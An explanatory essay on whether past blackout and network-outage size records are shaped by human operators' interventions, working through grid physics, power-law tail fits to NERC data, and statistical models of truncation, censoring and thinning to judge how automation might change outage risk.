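# Do past outage sizes depend on human operators? Using blackout and network-failure records when automated systems take over the response

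## What an outage record contains and who acts during an outage

An outage record lists a network's past failures, usually with the date, place, rough cause and size of each. An insurer, a regulator or a grid planner may have decades of these sizes and want to know whether they indicate a limit on future ones. One common method is to fit a curve to the sizes and estimate how often larger failures should occur. This assumes that future failures will develop the way past ones did. But people were watching these networks when they failed. They could disconnect some customers, isolate a fault or halt a change that was going wrong, and some failures may have stayed small because they did. If software takes over that work, estimates based on the old sizes could be wrong.

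The main North American record exists because of reporting rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces the grid's reliability standards, collects reports on blackouts that reach at least 50,000 customers or 300 megawatts of demand. (A megawatt supplies about 300 average US customers.) Hines, Balasubramaniam and Cotilla Sanchez (2009) analysed the reports from 1984 to 2006 in *Cascading failures in power grids*. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, a statistical study, uses rough data from a database based on US government incident reports. The database lists storms, human error, broken equipment and sabotage together, its completeness is unclear, and some entries lack a size. The study had 427 usable events for 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days.

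Operator error started 8 percent of the blackouts that Hines and colleagues counted. Their list of causes has no category for failures that operators stopped early, and it could hardly include one, because such failures may never reach the reporting threshold.

### Keeping a grid in balance

Grids store little electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. A mismatch changes the frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, which in North America should be 60 times a second (60 hertz). NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares the system to a water tank that pumps fill and customers drain. The water level, which is the same throughout the tank, represents the frequency. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US federal energy regulator, gives an example in which the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky causes frequency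 to dip as far away as Miami and Toronto.

An operator is a person who monitors and controls a power, telecom or computing network in real time. Grid operators work in control rooms, where they watch flows and voltages, adjust generation and talk to operators of neighbouring grids. The United States has about 101 balancing authorities, which match generation to demand in their own areas, and about 174 transmission operators, which are responsible for the transmission lines. Reliability coordinators oversee both across wider areas, and the eastern grid has 13.

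All of them follow a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component without pushing anything else past its limits. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describe real-time contingency analysis, the software that control rooms must run to check this by testing the grid's present state against possible losses. After a line or generator drops out, a grid that passed the check earlier may be unable to withstand another loss. According to FERC, operators generally have at most 30 minutes to return it to a state in which it can.

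Much of the response to a failure is automatic. Protection, meaning relays and other devices that disconnect equipment when measurements cross a set limit, can act in a fraction of a second. In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) sort outages by time, using the rule of thumb that protection finishes within a minute and operators usually finish within an hour. The times for balancing in the table below come from NERC.

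| Time after the disturbance | What responds | A person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to a minute | Protection | None, beyond choosing the settings beforehand |
| 0 to 12 seconds | The momentum of spinning generators, which slows the fall in frequency | None |
| 10 to 60 seconds | Automatic reserves, mainly governors that raise generator output | None |
| 1 to 10 minutes | Central dispatch software | Manual adjustments alongside the software |
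| 10 minutes to hours | Further reserves, rerouted power | Operators decide |
| Hours or longer | Repairs | Crews in the field |

### How an overload spreads

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure raises the strain on other components and causes them to fail. On a grid it often starts with an overloaded line. Alternating current flows along every path open to it and can't be steered with a valve, so when one line drops out, its current shifts almost instantly to parallel lines. If one of those lines now carries too much current, it heats up, expands and sags. If it sags close enough to a tree, current arcs across the gap, a relay detects the fault and disconnects the line, and the remaining lines have to carry the current from both lost lines.

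Heating takes time, and that time is the operator's opportunity. In 2006 Anghel, Werley and Motter, in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, treated a line as a thin rod that its own current warms and the wind cools. Suppose the line starts at temperature $T_0$, fails at $T_c$, and would settle at $T_e$ if it could survive that long. Their heating equation then gives the time to failure as

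$$t = \frac{1}{\nu}\,\ln\frac{T_e - T_0}{T_e - T_c},$$

where $\nu$ sets how fast the line sheds heat. The heating grows with the square of the power, so the time shrinks quickly as the overload rises. Take a line that has been running steadily at 80 percent of its rating. By this formula it lasts about four times as long at 10 percent over its rating as it does at 50 percent over.

Each lost line can further overload the remaining lines, so a cascade tends to speed up. Operators have time to act during the slow phase, which lasts minutes to hours, but only automatic devices can act during the fast phase, which lasts seconds to a few minutes.

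Overheating is only one of the mechanisms. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis*, by an engineering task force (Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues, 2008), lists voltage collapse, generators falling out of step, software faults, relays with hidden defects, and operators who do the wrong thing or nothing. Dobson and colleagues grouped 14 years of one utility's line outages into successive waves. In 60 percent of the steps from one wave to the next, the outages spread beyond the neighbouring lines, and half of the steps covered more than 100 miles. An operator who watches only the lines around the first fault will therefore miss many of the later outages.

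Load shedding, the operator's most drastic measure, means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Relays do it automatically when frequency falls too low. MRO, a regional reliability body, explains in *Managing periods of bulk power system instability* that operators order it manually when they have exhausted the other options and the system is still under stress. A NERC standard quoted by Baldick and colleagues required operators short of generation or transmission capacity to shed customers rather than risk a cascade. Load shedding also makes the outage record harder to interpret, because a cut large enough to report is recorded as a blackout even when it saves the rest of the grid.

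### Sizes and heavy tails

An outage's size can be measured by megawatts, customers, duration or unserved energy. Megawatts measure the demand that went unserved. The number of customers measures the outage's reach, but a customer is an account and may be a whole household or factory. The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off 50 million people but only about 15 million customers. Unserved energy combines megawatts with duration, so 1,000 megawatts lost for one hour counts the same as 100 megawatts lost for ten. Hines and colleagues think unserved energy arguably tracks cost most closely.

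The ranking of blackouts depends on how size is measured. In a table of the largest North American blackouts, an ice storm in April 1988 cut off 18,500 megawatts and 2.8 million customers, while the cascade of 10 August 1996 in the western grid cut off fewer megawatts (12,500) but far more customers (7.5 million). Some entries in the table are estimates based on 300 customers per megawatt, but neither of these fits that ratio, so the estimating didn't cause the reversal. The choice of measure also matters for judging operators, because their quick decisions mostly affect how far a failure spreads, while its duration depends heavily on repair.

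Outage sizes tend to have a heavy tail whichever measure is used, meaning that very large events are far more likely than under an exponential distribution. Suppose half of all blackouts above 1,000 megawatts also exceed 2,000. Under an exponential distribution, every further 1,000 megawatts halves the number, so one in 512 exceeds 10,000. Under a power law, every doubling of size halves the number, so one in ten exceeds 10,000. A power law makes P(size > s) proportional to $s^{-a}$, where $a$ is the tail exponent. In this example $a$ is 1, and a smaller $a$ means more very large events. Hines and colleagues found that a power law fits North American blackouts above roughly 1,000 megawatts well, while exponential-type curves predict far too few big ones.

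Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated the exponent for the customer cost of outages at five US utilities. The values ranged from 0.73 to 1.47, with four of the five at 1 or below. At 1 or below, the fitted curve has no finite average, so large blackouts have no typical cost. They also think it unlikely that the costliest blackout has already happened. They therefore extend the curve past the largest observed event to a maximum they chose, the cost of a total blackout lasting a month, which they call a rough estimate.

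The exponent also depends on the measure. For one utility in the northeastern United States, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) reports an exponent of 1.3 for the number of line outages and 0.83 for customer minutes without power. Only the first implies a finite average. The largest event in six years of the utility's data had 1,540 outages, and the paper estimates the largest possible event at about 5,000. The sizes alone therefore set no limit below an outage of the whole system.

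We can't learn much about operators from outage sizes either, at least in these data. A heavy tail can arise whether or not operators contribute to it. On local networks, extreme weather causes the large events, and operators can't stop a tree from falling on a line.

### The claim in three parts

The worry that records of past failures understate what will happen under automation depends on three claims: operators kept past failures smaller, the statistics include this effect without showing it, and automation removes it. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true. Different people have argued for different claims, but nobody seems to have argued for all three.

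The evidence that operators kept failures smaller comes mainly from simulation. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (2012) compares a model of the Swiss grid with and without an operator who responds to overloaded lines, and the operator prevents a high fraction of the blackouts above 200 megawatts. It attributes this to the fact that a big cascade usually needs many lines to fail one after another, which gives the operator more chances to step in. Anghel and colleagues likewise found a far smaller loss when their simulated utility shed load immediately than when it did nothing. But these simulated operators were programmed to help, while real operators also misread the situation or freeze.

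Anghel and colleagues complained that most earlier blackout models made the operator's response to unpredictable emergencies "very simple and, paradoxically, predictable". In the best-known family of these models, the cascade happens in an instant, and an optimisation routine then calculates how to adjust generation and disconnect as few customers as possible. These models leave out operator mistakes, such as looking at the wrong screen. Without a realistic operator, a model can't be used to estimate how much operators contributed to the outage sizes on record.

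Dobson and colleagues come closest to arguing that the statistics hide the operator's effect. They prefer real outage data to simulations because the data incorporate every mechanism of cascading, while a simulation includes only a few. Of the 6,687 cascades in their utility's record, 84 percent never spread beyond the first wave of outages. They attribute the rarity of large cascades to careful design and operation, but we can't tell from a list of outage times how much is due to spare capacity, protection, operators or luck. If one of these changes, the old percentages may no longer apply, though this is an inference from their work that they don't draw themselves.

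There is also reason to be careful about attributing the shape of the curve to operators. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) covers only connected lines that failed within the same minute, too fast for a control room to respond. In 93 percent of cases a single line was involved, yet the distribution of the number of lines still had a heavy tail, though a steep one.

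The boldest claim that automation removes the effect of human operators concerns financial markets. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports an abrupt shift from mixed trading by people and machines to a machine-only phase with frequent crashes that last less than 650 milliseconds. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, agree that high-frequency trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene. Markets are only loosely comparable to power grids. They have no real-time controller, as the 2012 paper points out, while grids have control rooms and have long relied on relays that act faster than any person.

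*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) argues that designers build autonomous AI for uncertainty that statistics can represent, while infrastructure crises involve uncertainty that statistics cannot. It recommends combining machine capability with human judgement, and argues that a simple human override is not enough. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI and the security of critical infrastructure, lists as a research question the conditions under which AI amplifies failures rather than dampening them. Neither paper measures whether automation makes outages larger, and it might make them smaller. Hines and colleagues believed that the right stress-relieving actions would have dramatically reduced most historical cascades, and they proposed automatic controllers to choose those actions. If they were right, the record of past outages could overstate the danger under automated control.

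## Write the claim as a statistical model

If operators kept past failures smaller, they changed the list of outage sizes, possibly by truncation, censoring or thinning. Truncation is an upper limit beyond which events don't occur or nobody records them. Censoring means recording an event at a smaller size than it would have reached, because something stopped it. Thinning means that fewer events occur but the mix of sizes stays the same. The difference matters for a forecast because removing an upper limit allows outages larger than any that were possible before, while undoing thinning only makes outages more frequent.

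### Truncation, censoring and thinning

Suppose that without operators, a grid would have 1,000 failures above 100 megawatts. With a tail exponent of 1, 100 of them would exceed 1,000 megawatts and 10 would exceed 10,000. Under truncation, no outage above 5,000 megawatts can appear in the record, so the 20 largest are missing and the rest are unchanged. Under censoring, an operator stops a cascade at 800 megawatts that would have reached 5,000, and it is recorded as 800. Under thinning, operators halt half of all failures before any customer loses power, and the other half grow as large as they would have without operators.

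The table shows how each would affect the counts. The last column refers to a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power law is a straight line and the tail exponent is its steepness. The censoring row assumes that operators step in at random moments and raise the exponent to 1.5.

| | Above 100 MW | Above 1,000 MW | Above 10,000 MW | Trace on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operators | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Straight line |
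| Truncation at 5,000 MW | 980 | 80 | 0 | Line bends down and ends |
| Censoring | 1,000 | 32 | 1 | Straight but steeper line |
| Thinning by half | 500 | 50 | 5 | Same slope, lower down |

An analyst could recognise only truncation from the sizes alone. Censoring is hard to detect because outage records don't flag it, whereas medical researchers flag patients who leave a trial early, so statisticians can allow for it. Thinning is even harder to detect because it doesn't change the distribution of sizes. To detect it, we'd need to know how many failures per year the same grid would have had without operators.

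### Estimating an upper limit

Statisticians call a power law that starts at some minimum size a Pareto distribution. In 2006 Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska, in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, worked out how to fit one that also has a maximum. With minimum $m$, maximum $M$ and exponent $a$, the formula is

$$P(S>s)=\frac{s^{-a}-M^{-a}}{m^{-a}-M^{-a}}, \qquad m\le s\le M.$$

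The curve is close to an ordinary power law far below $M$ and reaches zero at $M$. For the truncated grid in the table, the curve gives 8.2 percent of events above 1,000 megawatts, which is the 80 out of 980.

The usual way to estimate $M$ is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded sizes most probable. The resulting estimate of $M$ is the largest event in the record, because $M$ can't be lower than that and any higher value would make the recorded sizes less probable. The estimate is therefore almost always too low, and an insurer who relied on it would be assuming that no future outage can exceed the largest on record. Kagan and Schoenberg (2001), in *Estimation of the Upper Cutoff Parameter for the Tapered Pareto Distribution*, found a substantial bias in maximum-likelihood estimates of a more gradual cutoff that seismologists use for earthquake sizes.

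It's easier to test whether a limit exists at all. Aban and colleagues fit an unlimited power law and calculate how many events it predicts beyond the largest one on record. For 1,378 daily price changes of Amazon stock, the fitted curve predicts about five. If the curve were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.7 percent. They suggest that the stock exchange's automatic curbs on trading may explain the missing extremes. Cumming (1999), in *Parametric models of the fire-size distribution*, similarly found that an unlimited curve would seriously over-predict large forest fires in Alberta.

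The choice of model also changes the exponent. For the Amazon data it is 2.34 without a limit and 1.68 with one. *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes, 2015) points out that analysts often don't know whether a limit applies, and that this matters most when they extrapolate beyond the data.

If operators truncated outage sizes, we could make a simple estimate of the effect of removing them by keeping the exponent from the truncated fit and deleting the limit. Aban and colleagues make the same calculation for daily rainfall in Tombstone, Arizona. The amount expected about once in 20 years is 65.5 millimetres with the limit and 92.8 without it.

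However, a bend at the end of the line is weak evidence about operators, because any finite network produces one. In *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018) study a network of $N$ lines in which each failure adds load to the others and nobody intervenes. Near a critical load, the chance that at least $k$ lines fail follows a power law multiplied by $\sqrt{1-k/N}$. This factor is close to 1 for small cascades and falls to one half when three quarters of the lines fail.

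### Growth and stopping

To see which trace operators would leave, we need a model of how a failure grows and what stops it. The simplest one comes from Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, who wanted to explain why power laws are so common. Suppose a failure starts at size $s_0$ and grows at a constant rate $g$, so that its size after $t$ minutes is

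$$S=s_0\,e^{gt}.$$

It then reaches size $s$ after $\frac{1}{g}\ln(s/s_0)$ minutes. Suppose also that something stops it at a constant rate $h$. The stopping rate is the chance per unit of time that a growing failure comes to a halt. Because it is constant, a failure that has lasted an hour is as likely to stop in the next minute as one that has just begun, and the chance of lasting longer than $t$ minutes is $e^{-ht}$. To exceed size $s$, a failure has to last longer than it takes to get there, so

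$$P(S>s)=e^{-\frac{h}{g}\ln(s/s_0)}=\left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{-h/g}.$$

This is a power law with tail exponent $a=h/g$. Each doubling in size takes the same time, so the same fraction of failures survives each doubling.

The idea is much older than its use for networks. Aschwanden (2015), in *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics*, traces it to work by Willis and Yule in 1922 on plants and animals, and derives nearly the same result for solar flares. (Aschwanden's exponent is $1+h/g$ because it describes the density of events at a given size, not the share of events above it.)

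Now split the stopping rate into a physical part $h_p$, which covers spare capacity and protection, and an operator part $h_o$. If the two act independently, their rates add, and the exponent is

$$a=\frac{h_p+h_o}{g}.$$

Without operators, the tail exponent falls to $h_p/g$, and the chance of exceeding size $s$ rises by a factor of $(s/s_0)^{h_o/g}$, which grows with $s$. Neither distribution has a cutoff, so operators make a huge failure less likely but not impossible.

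In an invented example, a failure doubles in size every 10 minutes, so $g$ is about 0.069 per minute. Physical causes stop it at a rate of 0.05 per minute and operators at 0.04. The exponent is then 1.30 with operators and 0.72 without them. Removing the operators raises the chance of passing 100 times the starting size from 0.25 percent to 3.6 percent. This is about a 14-fold increase because a failure takes about 66 minutes to grow a hundredfold, and only one in 14 would go unstopped by operators for that long.

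With these numbers, about one failure in 1,000 would grow to more than 200 times its starting size while operators are present. Without operators, about one in 1,000 would grow to more than 14,000 times its starting size, or black out the whole grid if the grid is smaller than that. An analyst who had only the records from when operators were present could easily mistake 200 times for an upper limit.

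If software took over from the operators and stopped failures at the same rate of 0.04 per minute, the exponent would stay at 1.30. If failures grow ten times as fast and everything that stops them also acts ten times as fast, the cascades end sooner, but $h/g$ and the outage sizes stay the same. The exponent falls when growth speeds up by a larger factor than stopping does, and people are the part of the response least able to speed up.

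### A fast phase that operators cannot affect

The model so far gives operators the same chance of stopping a cascade in every minute, but they have no chance in the fast phase. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) found that its large simulated blackouts unfolded in two parts. For the first few steps, current reroutes over the remaining lines and hardly any demand goes unserved. The paper calls this the latent period and suggests that it may still be possible to stop the cascade then. It defines the end of the period as the point when the share of demand served falls below 95 percent. At about that point the share starts to drop rapidly, and it levels off towards the end.

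To add this to the model, let the fast phase begin at size $s_1$, with its own growth rate $g'$ and its own physical stopping rate $h'$. A failure larger than $s_1$ must first have survived the slow phase, so for $s>s_1$

$$P(S>s)=\left(\frac{s_1}{s_0}\right)^{-(h_p+h_o)/g}\left(\frac{s}{s_1}\right)^{-h'/g'}.$$

The operators' rate $h_o$ appears only in the first factor, the chance of entering the fast phase. Removing the operators multiplies the chance of every larger size by the same amount, $(s_1/s_0)^{h_o/g}$.

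Suppose the fast phase in the invented example begins at 10 times the starting size, and that growth and physical stopping both become 60 times faster there. The failure then doubles every 10 seconds, and the exponent in the fast phase is 0.72 with or without operators.

| Multiple of starting size | Chance of passing it if operators act throughout | If operators act only in the slow phase | Without operators |
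|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.96% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.013% | 0.18% | 0.69% |

Removing operators makes a thousandfold failure 54 times more likely if they can act throughout, but 3.8 times more likely if they can act only in the slow phase. In the second case, the factor is the same for every size above the threshold.

Saying that operators "truncated" the outage record is therefore imprecise. In the one-phase model, they censor failures and make the line steeper. In the two-phase model, they censor the small failures and thin the large ones. The largest possible outage, a blackout of the whole grid, is the same size with or without them. That leaves the claim that large failures would become more frequent without operators, which a test for truncation can't confirm or refute.

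The two-phase model does predict a visible trace, a kink at $s_1$ where the line becomes less steep. *Using Size-Frequency Distributions to Analyze Fire Regimes in Florida* describes kinked power laws for wildfires in a human-dominated landscape, with the kink at about 640 hectares for flatwoods fires and 290 hectares for swamp fires. Above those sizes the fires "exploded". A kink could have other causes, such as a change in the weather or the fuel. On a grid it may also be missing from the record, because cascades that operators stop in the latent period rarely reach the reporting threshold. The record would then show only the part above the kink, and its slope contains no information about operators.

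### Where the model fails

Real failures don't grow smoothly, but Reed and Hughes show that sizes still follow a power law in the upper tail when growth fluctuates randomly around a steady rate. These fluctuations do weaken the operators' effect in the example. Suppose the average size still doubles every 10 minutes, but individual failures typically end up a factor of 2.3 above or below the usual path. Reed and Hughes's formula then gives exponents of 1.19 and 0.80, and removing the operators makes a hundredfold failure about 6 times as likely, instead of 14. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) covers the harder case in which each step of growth may depend on the previous ones.

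A more serious objection is that blackouts may not grow by gradual multiplication. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that line failures split a grid into islands, at least one of which ends up short of power. The number of people affected depends mostly on the largest city involved. City sizes follow a power law, and in their model blackout sizes have the same exponent. In their simulations of the German grid, a single disconnection accounted for nearly 98 percent of blackouts at moderate load and 90 percent at high load. Changing the load-shedding rule changes how often large blackouts happen but not the exponent. If this is right, operators could make large blackouts rarer but could not change the exponent. The German grid was too small to reproduce the power law, so the simulations support the claim that blackouts grow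 in a few large jumps more than the claim about the exponent.

The load on the grid can also change the shape of the whole curve. *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2005) simulates 1,000 identical components, each of which passes a fixed extra load to all the others when it fails. At an average load of 60 percent of the failure limit, the sizes have a roughly exponential tail. At 80 percent, they follow a power law over part of the range. At 90 percent, there is an 80 percent chance that all 1,000 components fail, and cascades of intermediate size don't occur. The model has no time variable, so it has no stopping rate. Operators can also affect outage sizes by adjusting the load before anything fails, which a stopping rate leaves out.

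The other weak assumption is that the stopping rate stays constant as a failure grows. When growth and stopping both depend on size, the formula becomes

$$P(S>s)=\exp\left(-\int_{s_0}^{s}\frac{h(u)}{g(u)}\,\frac{du}{u}\right),$$

and the result is a power law only where the ratio $h/g$ is constant. Wildfire researchers have tested this. Reed and McKelvey, in *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires*, call it the extinguishment growth rate ratio, and in fire records from six North American regions it did not appear to be constant. One reason could be geometry. With a steady wind and uniform fuel, as *Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management* (2013) explains, the burned area grows with the square of time. The percentage growth rate then falls as the fire gets bigger, and a constant stopping rate gives a tail lighter than any power law.

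Firefighters and operators may also become less effective as the problem grows. Hulsey, Alderson and Carlson (2023), in *Birth-death-suppression Markov process and wildfires*, model a crew that can put out only so many burning parcels of land per hour, however large the fire is. Take a fire that starts with one parcel, where each parcel ignites 1.2 others on average before it burns out. By their formula, the fire has a one in six chance of never dying out without a crew. A crew that extinguishes parcels at the same rate as a single parcel burns out on its own cuts this to one in 36. As in the two-phase model, the crew prevents most fires from becoming large but has almost no effect on those that do.

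The same assumption would shrink the operators' effect in the invented grid example. If their stopping rate starts at 0.04 per minute and falls in inverse proportion to the failure's size, removing them makes a hundredfold failure 1.8 times as likely, rather than 14 times.

It's also possible that the rate rises with size, because a bigger failure sets off more alarms and draws in more people. If it rose in proportion to size, only one failure in about 58,000 would reach 20 times its starting size before operators stopped it. That is close enough to a cutoff that "truncation" would be a fair description. A rising rate seems less likely for power grids, though. Dobson and colleagues note that operators of a heavily loaded system have fewer options and are under more stress, and each line that fails adds to the load on the rest.

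## Examine the largest events in the record

If operators had imposed a rough upper limit on blackout size, a plot of past blackout sizes should bend downwards well below the size of the whole grid. Several groups have plotted these sizes, mostly from the same NERC list. The exponents they report appear to differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how they fitted the curve.

### Putting the exponents on one scale

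Some papers fit the density, which describes how common blackouts of roughly a given size are. Others fit the share of blackouts larger than a given size. If the share falls as $s^{-a}$, the density falls as $s^{-(a+1)}$, so we subtract 1 from a density exponent to get the tail exponent $a$.

Dobson, Newman and colleagues (2002), in *An Initial Complex Systems Analysis of the Risks of Blackouts*, used NERC's list for 1984 to 1998 and found an exponent of about 1.1 for load shed. Some of their plotted values exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, so this seems to be a density exponent. The tail exponent would then be 0.1, and blackouts above 10,000 megawatts would be about 80 percent as common as those above 1,000. On the western grid the true figure is nearer 7 percent. For unserved energy they give a range of 0.6 to 1.9, which is the margin of error of a single fit (1.23 ± 0.64).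 Converted to a tail exponent, the range is -0.4 to 0.9. A negative tail exponent is impossible because blackouts above a larger size can't outnumber those above a smaller one.

These low values probably come from fitting small blackouts along with large ones. Nesti and colleagues warn that a naive fit to all the data gives a tail exponent below 1, while fitting only the tail gives a higher one. Most later papers use a method by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, which fits a power law above each of many starting sizes and keeps the starting size that gives the closest fit to the data.

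Carreras, Newman and Dobson applied it to NERC data for 1984 to 2006 in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016). They separated the data for the eastern and western interconnections, the two largest grids in North America, and corrected the figures for four of the biggest western blackouts. NERC lists the cascade of 10 August 1996 at 12,500 megawatts, but later accounts put it at about 30,000. At the higher figure, it exceeds the 1988 ice storm in megawatts as well as in customers affected, so the two events seemed to rank differently on the two measures only because the first estimate was low.

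In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) covered the same years but scaled each blackout to demand in 2000, so a loss of 300 megawatts in 1984 counts as 498 megawatts. Nesti and colleagues used later US government reports, as did Biswas and Goehring (2018) in *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics*.

| Analysis | Years | Fitted above | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
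| Carreras and colleagues, west | 1984–2006 | 260 MW | 0.98 |
| Carreras and colleagues, east | 1984–2006 | 245 MW | 0.82 |
| Carreras and colleagues, North America | 1984–2006 | 850 MW | 1.16 |
| Hines and colleagues | 1984–2006 | 1,012 MW | 1.2 |
| Carreras and colleagues, North America | 1984–2006 | 90,000 customers | 0.82 |
| Hines and colleagues | 1984–2006 | 291,000 customers | 1.14 |
| Biswas and Goehring | 2002–2016 | 50,000 customers or somewhat more | 1.30 |
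| Nesti and colleagues | 2002–2018 | 140,000 customers | 1.31 |

The tail exponent is around 1, so a blackout ten times larger is roughly a tenth as common. Exponents in other countries are similar. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) lists density exponents for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China that convert to tail exponents between 0.6 and 0.9.

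The newest analyses add little about the largest outages. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) found exponents of 0.71 to 1.44 for customer minutes lost on five local US networks, close to their earlier figures for cost. The worst event amounted to 820 lost minutes per customer served, compared with 43,830 for the month-long total blackout that they again take as the maximum. *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) fits a line to how often each exact outage size occurred in Texas. Its exponents aren't comparable with the others because most large outages have a size that occurs only once, whether they affect 100,000 customers or a million.

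### Testing for a ceiling

Dobson and colleagues wrote in 2002 that the power law must end at "a finite cutoff near system size". But the curve they fitted to unserved energy starts to drop exponentially at about 16,300 megawatt-hours. The western grid supplies roughly 150,000 megawatts, so a total blackout there would exceed that amount in under seven minutes. The fit is weak evidence of a ceiling far below the size of the grid, because the margin of error on the exponent is so wide that a shallow line with an early cutoff and a steeper line without one could probably fit the same points.

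A better check is to calculate how many events a power law with no upper limit predicts beyond the largest on record. Aban and colleagues used this check on Amazon's share price. The table shows the results for the load-shed fits by Carreras and colleagues, using the size of the 2003 blackout from Hines and colleagues.

| Record | Largest blackout | Number predicted beyond it | Chance of seeing none without a ceiling |
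|---|---|---|---|
| West | 30,390 MW | 1.0 | 38% |
| East | 57,669 MW | 2.3 | 10% |
| North America | 57,669 MW | 0.9 | 40% |

For Amazon, the chance was 0.7 percent. None of the figures here is nearly that low, and the lowest is for the eastern grid, where a power law fits poorly anyway. The largest blackouts are about as large as we'd expect if there were no ceiling.

However, the test would miss most of the ceilings that matter. A 50,000-megawatt cap on western blackouts would have removed an expected 0.6 events from the 22-year record. The curve predicts a blackout of the whole western grid about once every 110 years, so we'd need about 330 years without one before its absence became statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

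The line gets steeper for larger blackouts. When Hines and colleagues started their fit at 300 megawatts, the exponent was 0.90; at 500 it was 0.97, and at about 1,000 it was 1.19. A ceiling at the size of the 2003 blackout would raise the exponent by only about 0.06 between the first and last of these, so it can't be the main cause. Missing reports of smaller blackouts would steepen the line in this way, and so would operators who became more effective as failures grew. The two-phase model predicts the opposite, a line that becomes less steep once cascades enter the fast phase. These fits show no such change, though it could lie below the reporting threshold.

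When analysts see no upper limit on outage size in the record, they tend to extrapolate beyond the largest events. Hines and colleagues did this to estimate the size of the blackout that North America should expect once in 100 years, and got 186,000 megawatts. That is about a quarter of peak demand in the continental United States in 2000 and more than the entire western grid carries. Lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 1.15 raises the estimate to 233,000 megawatts.

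### Grids that failed completely

No blackout has taken down all or nearly all of the eastern or western interconnection. Carreras and colleagues say it isn't clear whether such blackouts are so rare that none has happened yet or extremely unlikely to happen at all.

Smaller grids have gone down completely, or very nearly:

- Quebec, 13 March 1989. The province runs its own grid, out of step with its neighbours, and a solar storm set off a cascade. The table of large blackouts by Hines and colleagues puts the loss at 19,400 megawatts and 5.8 million customers, including some in New York.
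- Italy, 28 September 2003. Biswas and Goehring give the number affected as 56 million, nearly the whole population.
- Mainland Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025.

Italy, Spain and Portugal belong to the much larger European grid, most of which kept power. All of these systems had operators on duty, so having people in the control room does not by itself prevent a blackout from covering the whole grid. This rules out a human-set limit on blackout size for a grid the size of Quebec's, but not for the western interconnection, which is about eight times larger. A cascade has further to travel there, so distance and operators are both more likely to stop it.

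### Heavy tails without operators

The tail might have its present shape even if operators had never intervened. The older explanation is that grids drift towards a critical loading, beyond which failures spread easily. According to Dobson and colleagues, as demand grows, companies use the spare capacity until blackouts become common enough to force upgrades. The upgrades restore some margin, and demand starts to use it up again. OPA, their simulation of a grid that grows and gets upgraded, reproduces this drift.

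Their simplest model of the cascade itself is a branching process, in which each failure causes $\lambda$ further failures on average. At the critical point, where $\lambda$ is 1, the number of failed components follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. Below it, the power law holds only up to about

$$r_0=\frac{1}{\lambda-1-\ln\lambda}$$

failures, and larger cascades become exponentially rarer. With $\lambda$ at 0.9 the bend comes at about 190 failures, and with $\lambda$ at 0.75 at about 27, however many components the grid has. So even a clear bend far below the size of the grid would not prove that operators caused it. On the other hand, operators who stop some failures from spreading would lower $\lambda$, and the model can't separate their share from that of spare capacity.

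The evidence for self-organisation is suggestive but not strong. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, compared the blackout record with a simulated sandpile, the standard example of a system that organises itself this way. The two had similar distributions of event sizes, and large events in both clustered slightly over long periods. In the longer series to 2006, the clustering of load shed persisted in the east but not in the west. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* questions the comparison because the gaps between blackouts vary more than the sandpile model predicts. Carreras and colleagues reply that a slowly changing blackout rate explains the gaps, and that the timing of triggers is irrelevant to self-organisation.

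Biswas and Goehring provide better support for the role of loading. They split US outages by time of day and found a tail exponent of 1.15 by day and 1.78 at night, when demand is much lower. About 7 percent of daytime outages reach ten times the smallest size in the fit, compared with under 2 percent at night. Hines and colleagues mention that most utilities put more operators on duty in the daytime and at peak periods, so if staffing governed the tail, the daytime exponent should be the larger one. High load and afternoon storms evidently outweigh the effect of the extra staff, although we can't tell from this comparison how much worse daytime outages would be without them.

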